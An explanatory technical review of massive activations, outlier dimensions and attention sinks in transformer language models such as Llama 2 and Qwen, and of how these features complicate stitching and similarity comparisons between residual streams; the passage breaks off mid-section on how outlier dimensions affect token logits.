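# Massive activations, outlier dimensions and normalization as obstacles to residual stream compatibility

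## What would it mean for two residual streams to be compatible?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words, fragments of words, and punctuation marks. The model looks up each token in a table to get a vector, which is a list of a few thousand numbers. It then revises that vector step by step and converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

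Each layer revises the token vectors using two blocks. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta that appears often in this literature, has 32 layers and so 64 blocks. Its vectors have 4,096 coordinates, or channels.

No block overwrites the vector. Each one computes something and adds it on. The running total for a token is its residual stream, an idea that teaching notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, credit to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In the notation of Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, slightly simplified, the update at block $i$ is

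$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i)),$$

where $h_i$ is the state before the block and $F_i$ is whatever the block computes. Unrolled from the start, this gives

$$h_{i+1} = h_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{Norm}(h_j)).$$

The residual stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything earlier blocks have added. A large value stays in the stream until a later block adds its negative.

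The $\mathrm{Norm}$ in the formula rescales the vector to a fixed size before the block reads it. Engineers call this arrangement pre-norm: the blocks read a normalized copy, and the stream itself keeps whatever size it has. Two versions of the operation are common. For a vector $h$ with $d$ channels,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h - \mu\mathbf{1}}{\lVert h - \mu\mathbf{1} \rVert},$$

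where $\lVert h \rVert$ is the vector's length, $\mu$ is the average of its $d$ coordinates and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. (Real models also multiply each channel by a learned scale, and LayerNorm usually adds a learned shift. The next weight matrix can absorb both.) Doubling $h$ changes neither output. Adding the same number to every channel changes the output of RMSNorm but not that of LayerNorm.

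Every layer reads and writes vectors of the same width, so an engineer can feed the output of layer 10 straight into layer 20, or into another model of equal width. The two residual streams are compatible if the model still produces sensible output.

Two residual streams can be compatible without matching number by number. Suppose we apply one fixed rotation to every vector in the stream of a model with RMSNorm, and rewrite the weight matrices around the stream to compensate. RMSNorm depends only on a vector's length, which rotation preserves, so the altered model makes exactly the same predictions, even though the two streams would look unrelated channel by channel. This argument implies that individual channels should have no special meaning, but in trained models they do. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Anthropic tentatively attributed this to Adam, the usual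 training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each dimension.

Any test of compatibility therefore has to ignore some differences and count others. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde et al., 2023) lists the usual candidates for differences to ignore. Reordering the channels is a special case of an orthogonal transformation (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection), which preserves all distances and angles between vectors. Uniform scaling preserves angles and multiplies every distance by the same factor. An invertible linear transformation can stretch some directions and squash others, so in general it preserves neither distances nor angles. An affine transformation also adds a constant vector.

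### Three tests

The crudest test is to skip a layer in a single model, or swap two, and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Nothing is added between the newly connected layers to correct for a rotation of the stream or even a reordering of its channels. Normalization removes a uniform change of scale from the next block's input, but the block then adds its output to the unnormalized stream, where that output is too large or too small relative to the stream. If the model still predicts text well, that is strong evidence that the two layers use the stream in the same way. Failure is harder to interpret, because skipping a layer also removes its computation, and that loss alone may explain the damage even if the formats match.

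Connecting layers directly is very unlikely to work between separately trained models. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) points out that it fails even for two networks that are identical except for the order of their neurons. It can work between models with a common ancestor. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) studied copies of BERT, an older language model, that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. They took the ten copies that generalized best to a harder test and the ten that generalized worst, and joined the bottom of one copy to the top of another with no map in between. This revealed a difference between the two groups in the late layers. Joints in the early layers barely reduced accuracy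 for any pair. Once the bottom model supplied more than three quarters of the layers, joints between a good generalizer and a bad one lost a lot of accuracy, while joints within either group still lost almost none.

Stitching puts a map at the joint. One model, the sender, processes the input up to some layer. A simple trained map, the stitch, converts the sender's state, and the remaining layers of the receiver finish the job. The weights of both models stay fixed, and only the map learns. Bansal and colleagues score the result by its stitching penalty,

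$$\min_{s \in S}\; L(A_{>\ell} \circ s \circ B_{\le m}) \;-\; L(A),$$

where $B_{\le m}$ is the first $m$ layers of the sender, $A_{>\ell}$ is the part of the receiver after layer $\ell$, $L$ is the error on the task and $S$ is the set of maps that the researcher allows. The choice of $S$ settles which differences count. If $S$ contains only rotations, the penalty ignores rotations. If $S$ contains all affine maps, it also ignores stretching and constant offsets.

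If $S$ is expressive enough, it could solve the task by itself, and any sender would appear compatible. To rule this out, Bansal and colleagues also stitched an untrained, random network into a trained one, which added a lot of error. But trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights could be stitched together at every layer with at most about 3% extra error.

Results for language models are somewhat more mixed. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo et al., 2025) fitted affine maps $h \mapsto hP + b$ between the residual streams of smaller and larger models of one family. Stitching from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a next-token prediction loss of 3.08 (lower is better). The small model alone scores 3.07 and the medium one 2.77, so the stitched model did about as well as the small one. Stitching from Gemma-2 2B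 to Gemma-2 9B gave 3.28, which is worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). The loss from 9B to 2B was much lower, at 2.73.

A working stitch proves that the receiver can use the sender's information, but not that the two models represent it alike. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that a stitch between small image networks could reach high accuracy even when it fed a late layer's state into a much earlier layer of the receiver. They suspect that such stitches find a different representation that happens to work, rather than reproducing the one the receiver normally gets. A failed stitch doesn't prove incompatibility either, since the map may have been trained badly. Brown and colleagues stitched small language models to copies of themselves, where the perfect map changes nothing, and found that models with one kind of activation function did better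 than models with another. Some of any stitching penalty therefore comes from the difficulty of training the map.

To compute a similarity score, a researcher runs the same inputs through both models, stores the states, and reduces the two tables of vectors to a single number. Neither model has to work with the other's states, so the score doesn't directly measure whether it could.

These scores differ in which changes they ignore. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for matching combinations of channels, ignores every invertible linear change. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue that this ignores too much. They prove that once the vectors have at least as many channels as there are inputs, any score with this property gives the same answer for every representation of full rank. They also argue that the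 scale of a direction matters, because networks trained from different starting points have similar largest directions, and a score that ignores stretching discards that similarity. They propose linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA), which compares how the two models arrange the inputs relative to one another. It ignores rotation, uniform scale and constant offsets, and counts everything else. SVCCA, a variant of CCA, first discards the low-variance directions of each representation, so it ignores an invertible linear change only if the same directions are kept.

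Stitching and similarity scores can disagree. Bansal and colleagues compared image networks trained with and without labels, and found that CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never passed 3%. Their plausible explanation is that appending a thousand channels of random noise to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, whereas a stitch would drop the noise. Klabunde and colleagues warn that, conversely, a high score need not mean that two models behave alike, because the score may ignore a difference that affects their behavior. Stitching is more direct evidence on the narrow question of whether one model could run on another's state.

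### Massive activations, outlier dimensions and attention sinks

All three tests use the raw values in the stream, a few of which are enormous. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state (the states of all tokens at one layer). In Llama 2 7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 values per layer, with a median magnitude of about 0.2. At most four are massive, and the largest is around 2,600. They are always in channels 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first period or line break. An early feed-forward block writes them, and *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the trigger to a single channel of that block's input. Tokens and channels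 with massive activations are called spike tokens and spike channels.

An outlier dimension, which some papers call a "rogue dimension", is a channel that takes extreme values across most tokens. The table shows the difference with invented numbers whose sizes are typical of Llama 2 7B.

| Token | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | **2,600** | **7.9** | −0.1 |
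| Second | −0.3 | 0.4 | **8.4** | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.1 | −0.2 | **8.1** | 0.3 |
| Fourth | 0.2 | 0.1 | **8.8** | −0.2 |

The massive activation is a single cell in channel 2. Channel 3 is an outlier dimension because the whole column stands out from the others, though none of its values is close to 100. Sun and colleagues checked whether massive activations occur in outlier dimensions. They used an earlier, looser criterion, which counts a channel as an outlier if its magnitude exceeds 6.0 in at least 6% of tokens and a quarter of the layers on nearly every text. They found 10 such channels in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of which contained massive activations.

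An attention sink is defined by attention weights, so no cell of the table could show one. For each token, an attention block distributes weights that sum to one over that token and the tokens before it. A sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of this weight regardless of the token's meaning. Sinks and massive activations tend to fall on the same tokens, which is one reason people confuse them.

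These extremes also appear in newer models. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied the same two thresholds to 24 more recent open checkpoints, taking the median within a single token. Twenty met both, and the peak in one version of Gemma 3 was close to 700,000. The cutoff is a little arbitrary, though. One small Qwen model missed it despite a peak of 7,968, because its typical values were also large.

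In Llama 2 7B, the later layers need the massive activations, but these values work like constants and carry almost no information about the particular text. When Sun and colleagues set the model's four massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead replaced the same four values with their averages over other texts, performance stayed the same.

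Massive activations make a failed comparison between two residual streams hard to interpret. Llama 2 13B has them in channels 2100 and 4743, and only at the first token, whereas Llama 2 7B can also have them at a period. A stitching map from 13B to 7B would therefore have to turn an ordinary vector at a period token into one with a value in the thousands. This mismatch may reflect a real difference in how the two models compute. Alternatively, the models may treat ordinary content in much the same way, while a handful of constants swamps the fitted maps and similarity scores. The incompatibility would then be an artifact of how researchers compare models. To test this, researchers can supply the receiving model with the constants it needs, keep the extreme values from dominating the fit and the score, and repeat the comparison. If the extreme values were the only problem, the mismatch should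 disappear.

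## Where do massive activations come from, and how are they tied to attention sinks?

Researchers discovered the spikes and the sinks separately. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel reported channels with extremely large values in GPT-2, and in 2022 Dettmers and colleagues found extreme values in a few channels of larger models. Xiao and colleagues described attention sinks in 2023 in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They found that a model that discards old tokens to save memory on long texts stays stable if it keeps the sink tokens. They proposed that sinks form because attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant.

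That left the question of which phenomenon causes the other. According to Chen and colleagues, Bondarenko and colleagues (2023) traced the extreme values to attention heads learning to make no update to the residual stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) argued the opposite, that the extreme values create the sinks by acting as a fixed bias. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues (not the Sun who co-wrote the 2024 paper) object that the earlier explanations are mostly descriptive, and they look for the computation that produces the extreme values.

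### From block 4 to block 62

Sun and colleagues tracked the three largest channel values in the residual stream of Llama 2 7B after every block. Through the first three blocks, the values for a sentence's first token are about as large as any other token's. Then block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, outputs a vector with enormous values in the two spike channels, and the residual connection adds that vector to the stream.

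Those values barely change over the next 57 blocks, because the intermediate blocks typically add amounts to the spike channels that are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the spike. Block 62, the feed-forward block of the second-to-last layer, then outputs values of about the same size with the opposite sign. This returns the running total to the normal range, with only the last layer left to run before the model makes its prediction.

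Sun and colleagues call the block that writes the spike a step-up block and the block that cancels it a step-down block. They found the same pattern in other Llama and Qwen models, though sometimes several blocks together write or cancel the spike. In the table, odd numbers are attention blocks and even numbers are feed-forward blocks.

| Model | Number of blocks | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
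| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Every step-up block in the table is a feed-forward block in the first fifth of the network. The step-down blocks, which cancel the spike, come very late and vary more in type. Attention blocks help cancel the spike in three of the models, and in Qwen3 14B an attention block does so alone. In Llama 3 8B the step-down block is number 64, the last one, so the spike is present until the end of the network.

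Not every recent model follows this pattern. Chen and colleagues plotted the largest value in each layer for their 24 open checkpoints and saw two shapes. Qwen2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS have the sudden jump and long plateau. In Qwen3.5 and Gemma, the largest value grows more smoothly with depth and often peaks in the later layers. Chen and colleagues describe this difference only qualitatively, without a classifier to separate the two groups. Still, the explanation that one early block produces the massive activations fits the first group much better than the second.

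### How one block produces a value in the thousands

The block's input is modest, because normalization has just rescaled it. So the block itself must do the amplifying.

A feed-forward block in a Llama-style model contains thousands of hidden units. Each unit $i$ has two weight vectors, $g_i$ (the gate) and $u_i$, and it takes the dot product of each with the normalized input $x$. It passes the gate's result through a function called SiLU, multiplies the two numbers, and adds the product to output channel $k$ with weight $w_{ki}$:

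$$F(x)_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For a large positive $z$, SiLU returns nearly $z$. For a large negative $z$, it returns nearly zero. Sun and colleagues ran 1,024 sentences through Llama 2 7B and compared the gate values before and after SiLU. For spike tokens in the step-up and step-down blocks, both the direction and the length of the gate vector stayed largely the same, so they drop SiLU from the formula:

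$$F(x)_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x) = x^\top S_k\, x.$$

Here $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. Each term multiplies two projections of the same input, so the output is quadratic.

The eigenvalues of $S_k$ determine how strongly the block amplifies different input directions. For an ordinary channel, none of them stands out. For a spike channel, a single eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The cause is visible in the weights. A few hidden units have gate and up vectors, $g_i$ and $u_i$, that point almost the same way, and an unusually large output weight $w_{ki}$ connects those units to the spike channel. If both vectors point along a direction $s$, the unit computes a multiple of $(s \cdot x)^2$. This gives

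$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda_k (s \cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta,$$

where $s$ is the unit eigenvector, $\theta$ is the angle between it and the input, and $d$ is the number of channels. The last step uses the fact that RMSNorm gives $x$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$.

The preprint gives that last step as $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ instead. This must be a slip, since the line above it has the squared projection, and squaring $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ gives $d\cos^2\theta$. The square makes the block much more selective. If one token has a cosine of 0.8 with the trigger direction and another has 0.05, the first token's output is 256 times the second's under the correct formula, but only 16 times under the printed one.

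The spike channels of a model share nearly the same eigenvector $s$. An input that points along $s$ activates them all at once, and the ratio between two spike values is the ratio of their eigenvalues, whatever the token. Spikes are rare because most tokens have only a tiny projection on $s$, and squaring makes it even smaller. Sun and colleagues also found that, in Llama 2 7B, only the step-up and step-down blocks have such unusually large matrices $S_k$. The other feed-forward blocks have the same design but lack the weights to produce a spike.

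### Why the first token spikes, and sometimes a period

Sun and colleagues tested whether spikes depend on the token or its position by placing every token in each model's vocabulary at the start of a text. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens spiked, depending on the model. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 did. The same tokens rarely spike later in a text, so spiking depends almost entirely on position.

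The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so every head must put all of its attention on the token itself. The attention block then reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix, the same for every prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that this matrix steers the first token toward the trigger direction, and that the step-up block then produces the massive activation.

The argument is incomplete, because a fixed linear map doesn't by itself send 32,000 different vectors in the same direction. It has to amplify something that nearly all of them share. The exceptions are consistent with this explanation. They are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data, and their embeddings are still close to their random starting values, probably because training seldom updated them. They may therefore never have acquired what the other tokens share.

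Delimiters such as periods and line breaks can also develop massive activations, but less directly than first tokens. Their starting vectors align closely with the learned scales of the normalization step, so they are unusually long after normalization. Many early attention heads then put most of their weight on the delimiter itself, regardless of what came before. This leaves the delimiter cut off from its context, nearly as a first token is, and the same fixed maps move it toward the trigger direction. In Llama 2 13B, however, delimiters don't spike.

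### From spike to sink

After the step-up block, the spike token's other channels still carry information about its word, but little of it reaches the next block. Normalization divides the whole vector by a length that the spikes dominate, so only the spike channels remain large. The ratios between those channels are nearly fixed, so any two spike tokens give the next block almost identical inputs. Sun and colleagues confirmed this in Llama 2 7B, where the vectors of different spike tokens point in various directions before the step-up block but have cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

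An attention head can use a vector that never changes. The head computes a query and a key for every token, and the weight a token gives to another grows with the dot product of its query and the other token's key. The key is a linear function of the normalized vector. A spike token's normalized vector is nonzero in only a few channels, so its key combines a few rows of the key matrix. Sun and colleagues found that these keys usually vary along only one or two dimensions, although a Llama head has 128.

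Training can therefore place the queries of ordinary tokens near this one fixed key. In heads where this happens, the spike token receives most of the attention on almost any text, making it a sink. In other heads, ordinary queries lie about as close to the spike key as to the ordinary keys, and attention depends on content. Part of the evidence for this geometry comes from Sun and colleagues' t-SNE plots of the queries and keys in one head of each kind. t-SNE reduces many dimensions to two and can distort distances. The near-constant keys follow directly from the arithmetic.

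Sun and colleagues interpret the sink as a way for an attention head to control how much it contributes. The sink token supplies nearly the same vector each time, so attention to it brings in little information from the text. Heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens, so a sink lets them exclude distant text. The spike is a convenient way to produce this nearly constant vector, but some models they trained with different normalization formed sinks without spikes.

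### What sets off the spike?

Two later papers give different accounts of the trigger. The first, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), locates the whole event in one layer and argues that the layer's normalization step and feed-forward weights work together. In its case study, Qwen3-4B, this is layer 7.

Up to that layer, normalization gives the first token and the others outputs of similar size. At layer 7 the first token's output becomes much larger. Its values lie mostly in the channels with the largest learned scales, so the scales boost it more than they boost other tokens. Shi and colleagues then measured how far each token's vector concentrates in a few dimensions as it passes through the feed-forward block. They used

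$$C_t = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_{t,i}^2}{\sum_j h_{t,j}^2}\right)^2,$$

which equals 1 if a single channel holds everything and $1/d$ if all the channels have equal size. The gap between the first token and the others peaks at layer 7 after each of the block's three weight matrices. The authors conclude that the feed-forward block generates the spike while the normalization before it regulates the size.

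This agrees with the step-up account on most points and adds the role of the learned scales, which Sun and colleagues fold into the weight matrices, so they don't appear separately in the quadratic formula. The claim that one layer explains everything is too strong, because Qwen2.5 7B has two step-up blocks in different layers, and the models with gradual growth have no obvious emergence layer.

Shi and colleagues report that sinks emerge in the layer right after the spike. But their attention maps also show a sink in layer 7, where the attention block runs before the feed-forward block that writes the spike. They attribute this early sink to a near-constant direction that the first token had already settled into. If so, that direction can support a sink before the massive value exists.

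Shi and colleagues also tried weakening the effect by setting some channels of the first token to zero just before each attention block, from the emergence layer onward. They chose the channels with the largest learned scales. Masking a tenth of the channels weakened the sink and raised a fine-tuned model's average on five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9, while masking all of them lowered the average to 37.9. The half-point gain is weak evidence that the spike was hurting performance, but the collapse fits the earlier finding that trained models depend on these constants. When they applied the full mask during fine-tuning as well, the average recovered to 62.2, which suggests that fine-tuning can remove part of this dependence.

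The second paper narrows the trigger to the value in a single channel. Mao and colleagues fed random five-token sequences to Llama 3.2 1B and looked at the normalized input to the step-up block. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in channel 894 and absolute values below 2 in every other channel. The other four tokens had values between about −0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894, which the paper calls the massive activation gating channel.

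To test whether the channel causes the spike, they built inputs from random numbers unrelated to any text. The block produced massive activations when they moved the largest number into channel 894, but not when they moved it into channel 0 or channel 1742.

They also worked out that as the value $x$ in the gating channel grows, the gates with a positive weight on that channel open and the rest close. Each open unit multiplies two quantities that are both roughly proportional to $x$, so the output approaches $x^2 y^*$, where $y^*$ is a vector that depends only on the weights. In Llama 3.2 1B, one hidden unit out of 8,192 almost completely determines $y^*$, and that unit's output weights are already spike-shaped, large in a few channels and small elsewhere. Mao and colleagues found a gating channel in six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It is channel 310 in Llama 2 7B and channel 4626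 in QwQ-32B. In three of the six models, the value has to be strongly negative to trigger the spike.

### How much do these accounts disagree?

According to Mao and colleagues, the earlier explanation by Sun and colleagues assumes that SiLU leaves the gate values of spike tokens nearly unchanged, which is true for only a small number of models. To check this assumption, they compared the first token's gate vector before and after SiLU using two scores. Values near 1 on both would support the assumption.

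| Model | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

They judge that only Llama 2 7B satisfies the assumption, and only approximately. The assumption clearly does not describe the whole block in the two Qwen-family models at the bottom.

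This evidence weakens the quadratic amplifier account less than it seems to. Sun and colleagues demonstrated the near-identity step in Llama 2 7B and stated that other models differ in the details. The scores also cover thousands of hidden units, whereas one to three units produce most of the spike. If those few units have large positive gate values, SiLU barely changes those values, and the output is still quadratic even if every other gate is closed. Mao and colleagues' own limit depends on the same behavior. Their complaint that the earlier account overlooks the input to the block also seems unfair, since Sun and colleagues explain in a section of their paper how first tokens and delimiters come to line up with the trigger direction.

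The two accounts would coincide if the trigger direction $s$ pointed almost entirely along the gating channel. One could check this for Llama 2 7B by computing how much of the dominant eigenvector lies in channel 310.

One of Mao and colleagues' own experiments suggests that the match is imperfect. They overwrote only channel 894 of the first token with various constants and measured, across ten sentences, the share of attention that token received in the next layer. With the normal value of about 8.8, the share was 0.89. It stayed near 0.89 for every constant down to −2.5, including zero, which should have removed the sink if a large positive value were necessary. The share fell to about 0.46 only once the constant reached −7.5, and by −25 the massive activations had disappeared.

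A likely explanation is that the other channels also help open the decisive gate. The gate value is $g_{894}\,c + b$, where $c$ is the constant and $b$ is the contribution from all the other channels. If the gate value changes sign at around $c = -5$, then $b$ is equivalent to about 5 units of channel 894, which normally supplies 8.8. Setting the channel to zero would then shrink the spike without eliminating it, and the next layer would still receive nearly the same vector after normalization. If so, channel 894 is the largest component of the trigger direction, but the gate depends on the whole direction.

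None of this explains why training settles on a particular channel. Mao and colleagues leave that question open, as well as the case of models whose trigger may involve several channels.

### Does removing the spike remove the sink?

If the spike produces the sink, removing the spike from a trained model should remove the sink too. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) tested this in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m and Llama 3 8B. Each text began with a special start token. Between every pair of consecutive layers, Li clamped the three channels with the largest spikes in each model, fixing their values to zero or to a per-layer median. As a control, Li clamped three random channels.

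The table gives the average share of attention on the first token and the prediction loss.

| Model | Attention on first token, before → after | Loss, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.547 → 0.550 | 3.8 → 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 → 0.713 | 3.4 → 9.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.675 → 0.049 | 3.2 → 14.1 |

The sink disappeared in Llama but survived in the other two models, growing slightly in Pythia. Clamping random channels raised the loss by at most 0.18. All three models therefore need their spike channels to predict text, but the sink depends on them only in Llama.

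Llama was so badly damaged that its sink could have vanished for many reasons. Its loss of 14.1, assuming the usual unit of nats, is worse than guessing uniformly among its 128,256 tokens. But two observations suggest a more specific effect. Attention from each token to itself and to the token just before it stayed almost the same, at 4% to 5% each. The attention freed from the sink spread over many tokens and didn't collect at a new one.

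Li was mainly interested in how sinks affect the mixing of information between tokens. He used the Kreiss constant, which indicates how much repeated application of an attention pattern can amplify differences between tokens before it averages them away. In Llama, the constant rose from 1.4 to 7.4 when the sink disappeared, which is close to its value for shuffled attention patterns. Li concludes that sinks dampen this temporary amplification.

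He also rejected the idea that spikes themselves result from such amplification by attention, because the spike never came after the sink. For each model, he found the layer where the first token's largest value jumps the most and the layer where attention to that token jumps the most. The spike came two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

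Li attributes the contrast between the models to their design. Llama uses RMSNorm and encodes a token's position by rotating all of its queries and keys, while GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm and handle position differently. This explanation is plausible, but with only three models, the effect of these design choices is hard to separate from that of other differences, such as Llama being about 20 times larger than Pythia. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for each position at the input, so a head could in principle identify the first token without any spike.

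Li's test used only eight sequences and clamped only the top three channels, so any weaker spike channels stayed active. Clamping a channel also erases the other tokens' values in that channel, so the missing spikes may not account for all of the extra loss. The 2024 experiment on Llama 2 7B was more precise because it changed just four values. Mao and colleagues changed only one number at one token, and about half of the attention on the first token remained. Together, these results make a good case that spikes cause most of the sink in Llama models, but they don't support the same claim for GPT-2 or Pythia.

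### The channel numbers differ from model to model

To run the test, Li had to list each model's spike channels. They are 138, 378 and 447 in GPT-2; 130, 357 and 966 in Pythia-410m; and 788, 1384 and 4062 in Llama 3 8B. Sun and colleagues found the same three channels in Llama 3 8B by looking for unusually large matrices $S_k$ in its weights.

Llama 2 7B has the same width as Llama 3 8B but different spike channels. Feeding Llama 3 8B's middle-layer state directly into Llama 2 7B would give the first token huge values in three channels where Llama 2 7B normally has none, and ordinary values in the two channels that supply its constant key. Reordering the channels wouldn't fully fix this, because Llama 3 8B spreads its constant vector over at least three channels and Llama 2 7B over two. A stitch between the models has to convert one constant vector into the other, as well as translate the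 information about the text in their residual streams.

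## Why do some dimensions stay extreme for almost every token?

A researcher comparing two residual streams can remove most massive activations by excluding the first token. This does not remove an outlier dimension, which is as extreme at the fiftieth token as at the first. In the table of invented values for Llama 2 7B, deleting the top row removes the 2,600 in channel 2 but leaves the column of eights in channel 3.

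Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, recorded only the last token of 100-word passages, so their data included no first tokens. They still found 4 to 38 outlier dimensions in the last layer of each of eight models, but no massive activations when they searched the same layer for them.

Subtracting each channel's average doesn't solve the problem either. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 2,048 tokens, the largest channel held about 9% of the remaining variance on average across models, and the top five held about 19%. In a model with 4,096 channels, an equal share would be 0.02%. The largest channel's share ranged from 1% to 17% across models.

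Studies also disagree about what counts as an outlier dimension. Macocco and colleagues require a dimension's median value to be in the top 1% of all values in the layer by magnitude. Others require its variance to be at least five times the average. A dimension that stays near 8 meets the first requirement but not the second, so results about one kind of outlier may not apply to the other.

### Word frequency in BERT

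Early work on the purpose of these dimensions studied BERT, which fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. BERT also normalizes the stream after each block, so the learned scale and shift of each LayerNorm act directly on the stream. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found in *BERT Busters* that a few of these learned values were unusually large, always in the same channels, and that the model performed worse without them.

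*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on BERT-base. They set the LayerNorm scale and shift to zero in channels 308 and 381 at every layer, which changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. Zeroing two random channels instead had no effect.

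When BERT processed Wikipedia text, each token's value in the two channels correlated with how often that token occurs in text like BERT's training data. The correlation reached about 0.5 in some layers, far above that of random channels. The overall pattern held without the special tokens that open and close every BERT input.

Token frequency explains channel 381 better than channel 308. The correlation between frequency and channel 381 peaks in layers 4 to 6, where removing the channel also does the most damage. For channel 308, the correlation is strong in the early layers and fades later, but removing the channel hurts the prediction of masked words most in the late layers. The frequency of the input token doesn't explain what channel 308 does there.

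Puccetti and colleagues then tried to show causation by training three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights on altered text. The first model's text had a separator token after every sentence, and the second's had about a tenth as many separators. For the third, they randomly swapped many common words for rare ones, which flattened the frequency distribution. They then removed from each model the channel whose removal did the most damage and measured accuracy on the same task.

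| Training text | Full model | Worst channel removed |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| A tenth as many separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Common words swapped for rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The model trained on the flattened text barely depends on any one channel, as the frequency explanation predicts. But swapping words also ruins sentences, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that a worse model may have less performance to lose. The middle row also fits the explanation poorly. If frequent separators help create the outliers, fewer separators should weaken the effect, but the damage more than doubled. They suggest that this model had only one outlier dimension and so relied on it more.

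They also found two outlier dimensions in an image classifier, whose training data contains no words. Removing both cut its accuracy on a 100-category test from 92.5% to 84.9%. Skewed word counts therefore can't be the only cause of outlier dimensions.

### Yes-or-no answers in a single channel

In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) proposed a different role for outlier dimensions. They fine-tuned eight small language models on five yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Then they kept only the channel with the highest variance and looked for a single cutoff that separates the two answers.

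With one channel instead of the whole vector, GPT-2 lost only about 3% of the full model's accuracy on average. On film reviews, it scored 91.7% with one channel and 91.8% with the whole vector. The average loss was about 16% for BERT and about 19% for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Even in these models, a different channel sometimes worked. On one task, BERT lost 23% with its largest outlier dimension but less than 1% with its fifth largest.

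This is weaker evidence about the original models, because the test came after fine-tuning, which may have stored the answer in whichever channels already varied the most. Rudman and colleagues similarly think that fine-tuning adapts existing outlier dimensions to store information about the task. GPT-2's three largest outlier dimensions were the same before and after fine-tuning. So the study explains why removing these channels from a fine-tuned model is so harmful, but not how they became extreme.

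### How a near-constant value favors frequent words

Macocco and colleagues studied larger models that predict the next token, and they traced the effect all the way to the output. To predict a token, a model multiplies its final state by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score, or logit, for each token:

$$\mathrm{logit}_t = \sum_i c_i\, u_{ti},$$

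where $c_i$ is the state's value in channel $i$ and $u_{ti}$ is the entry for token $t$ in that channel. A higher logit means a higher probability.

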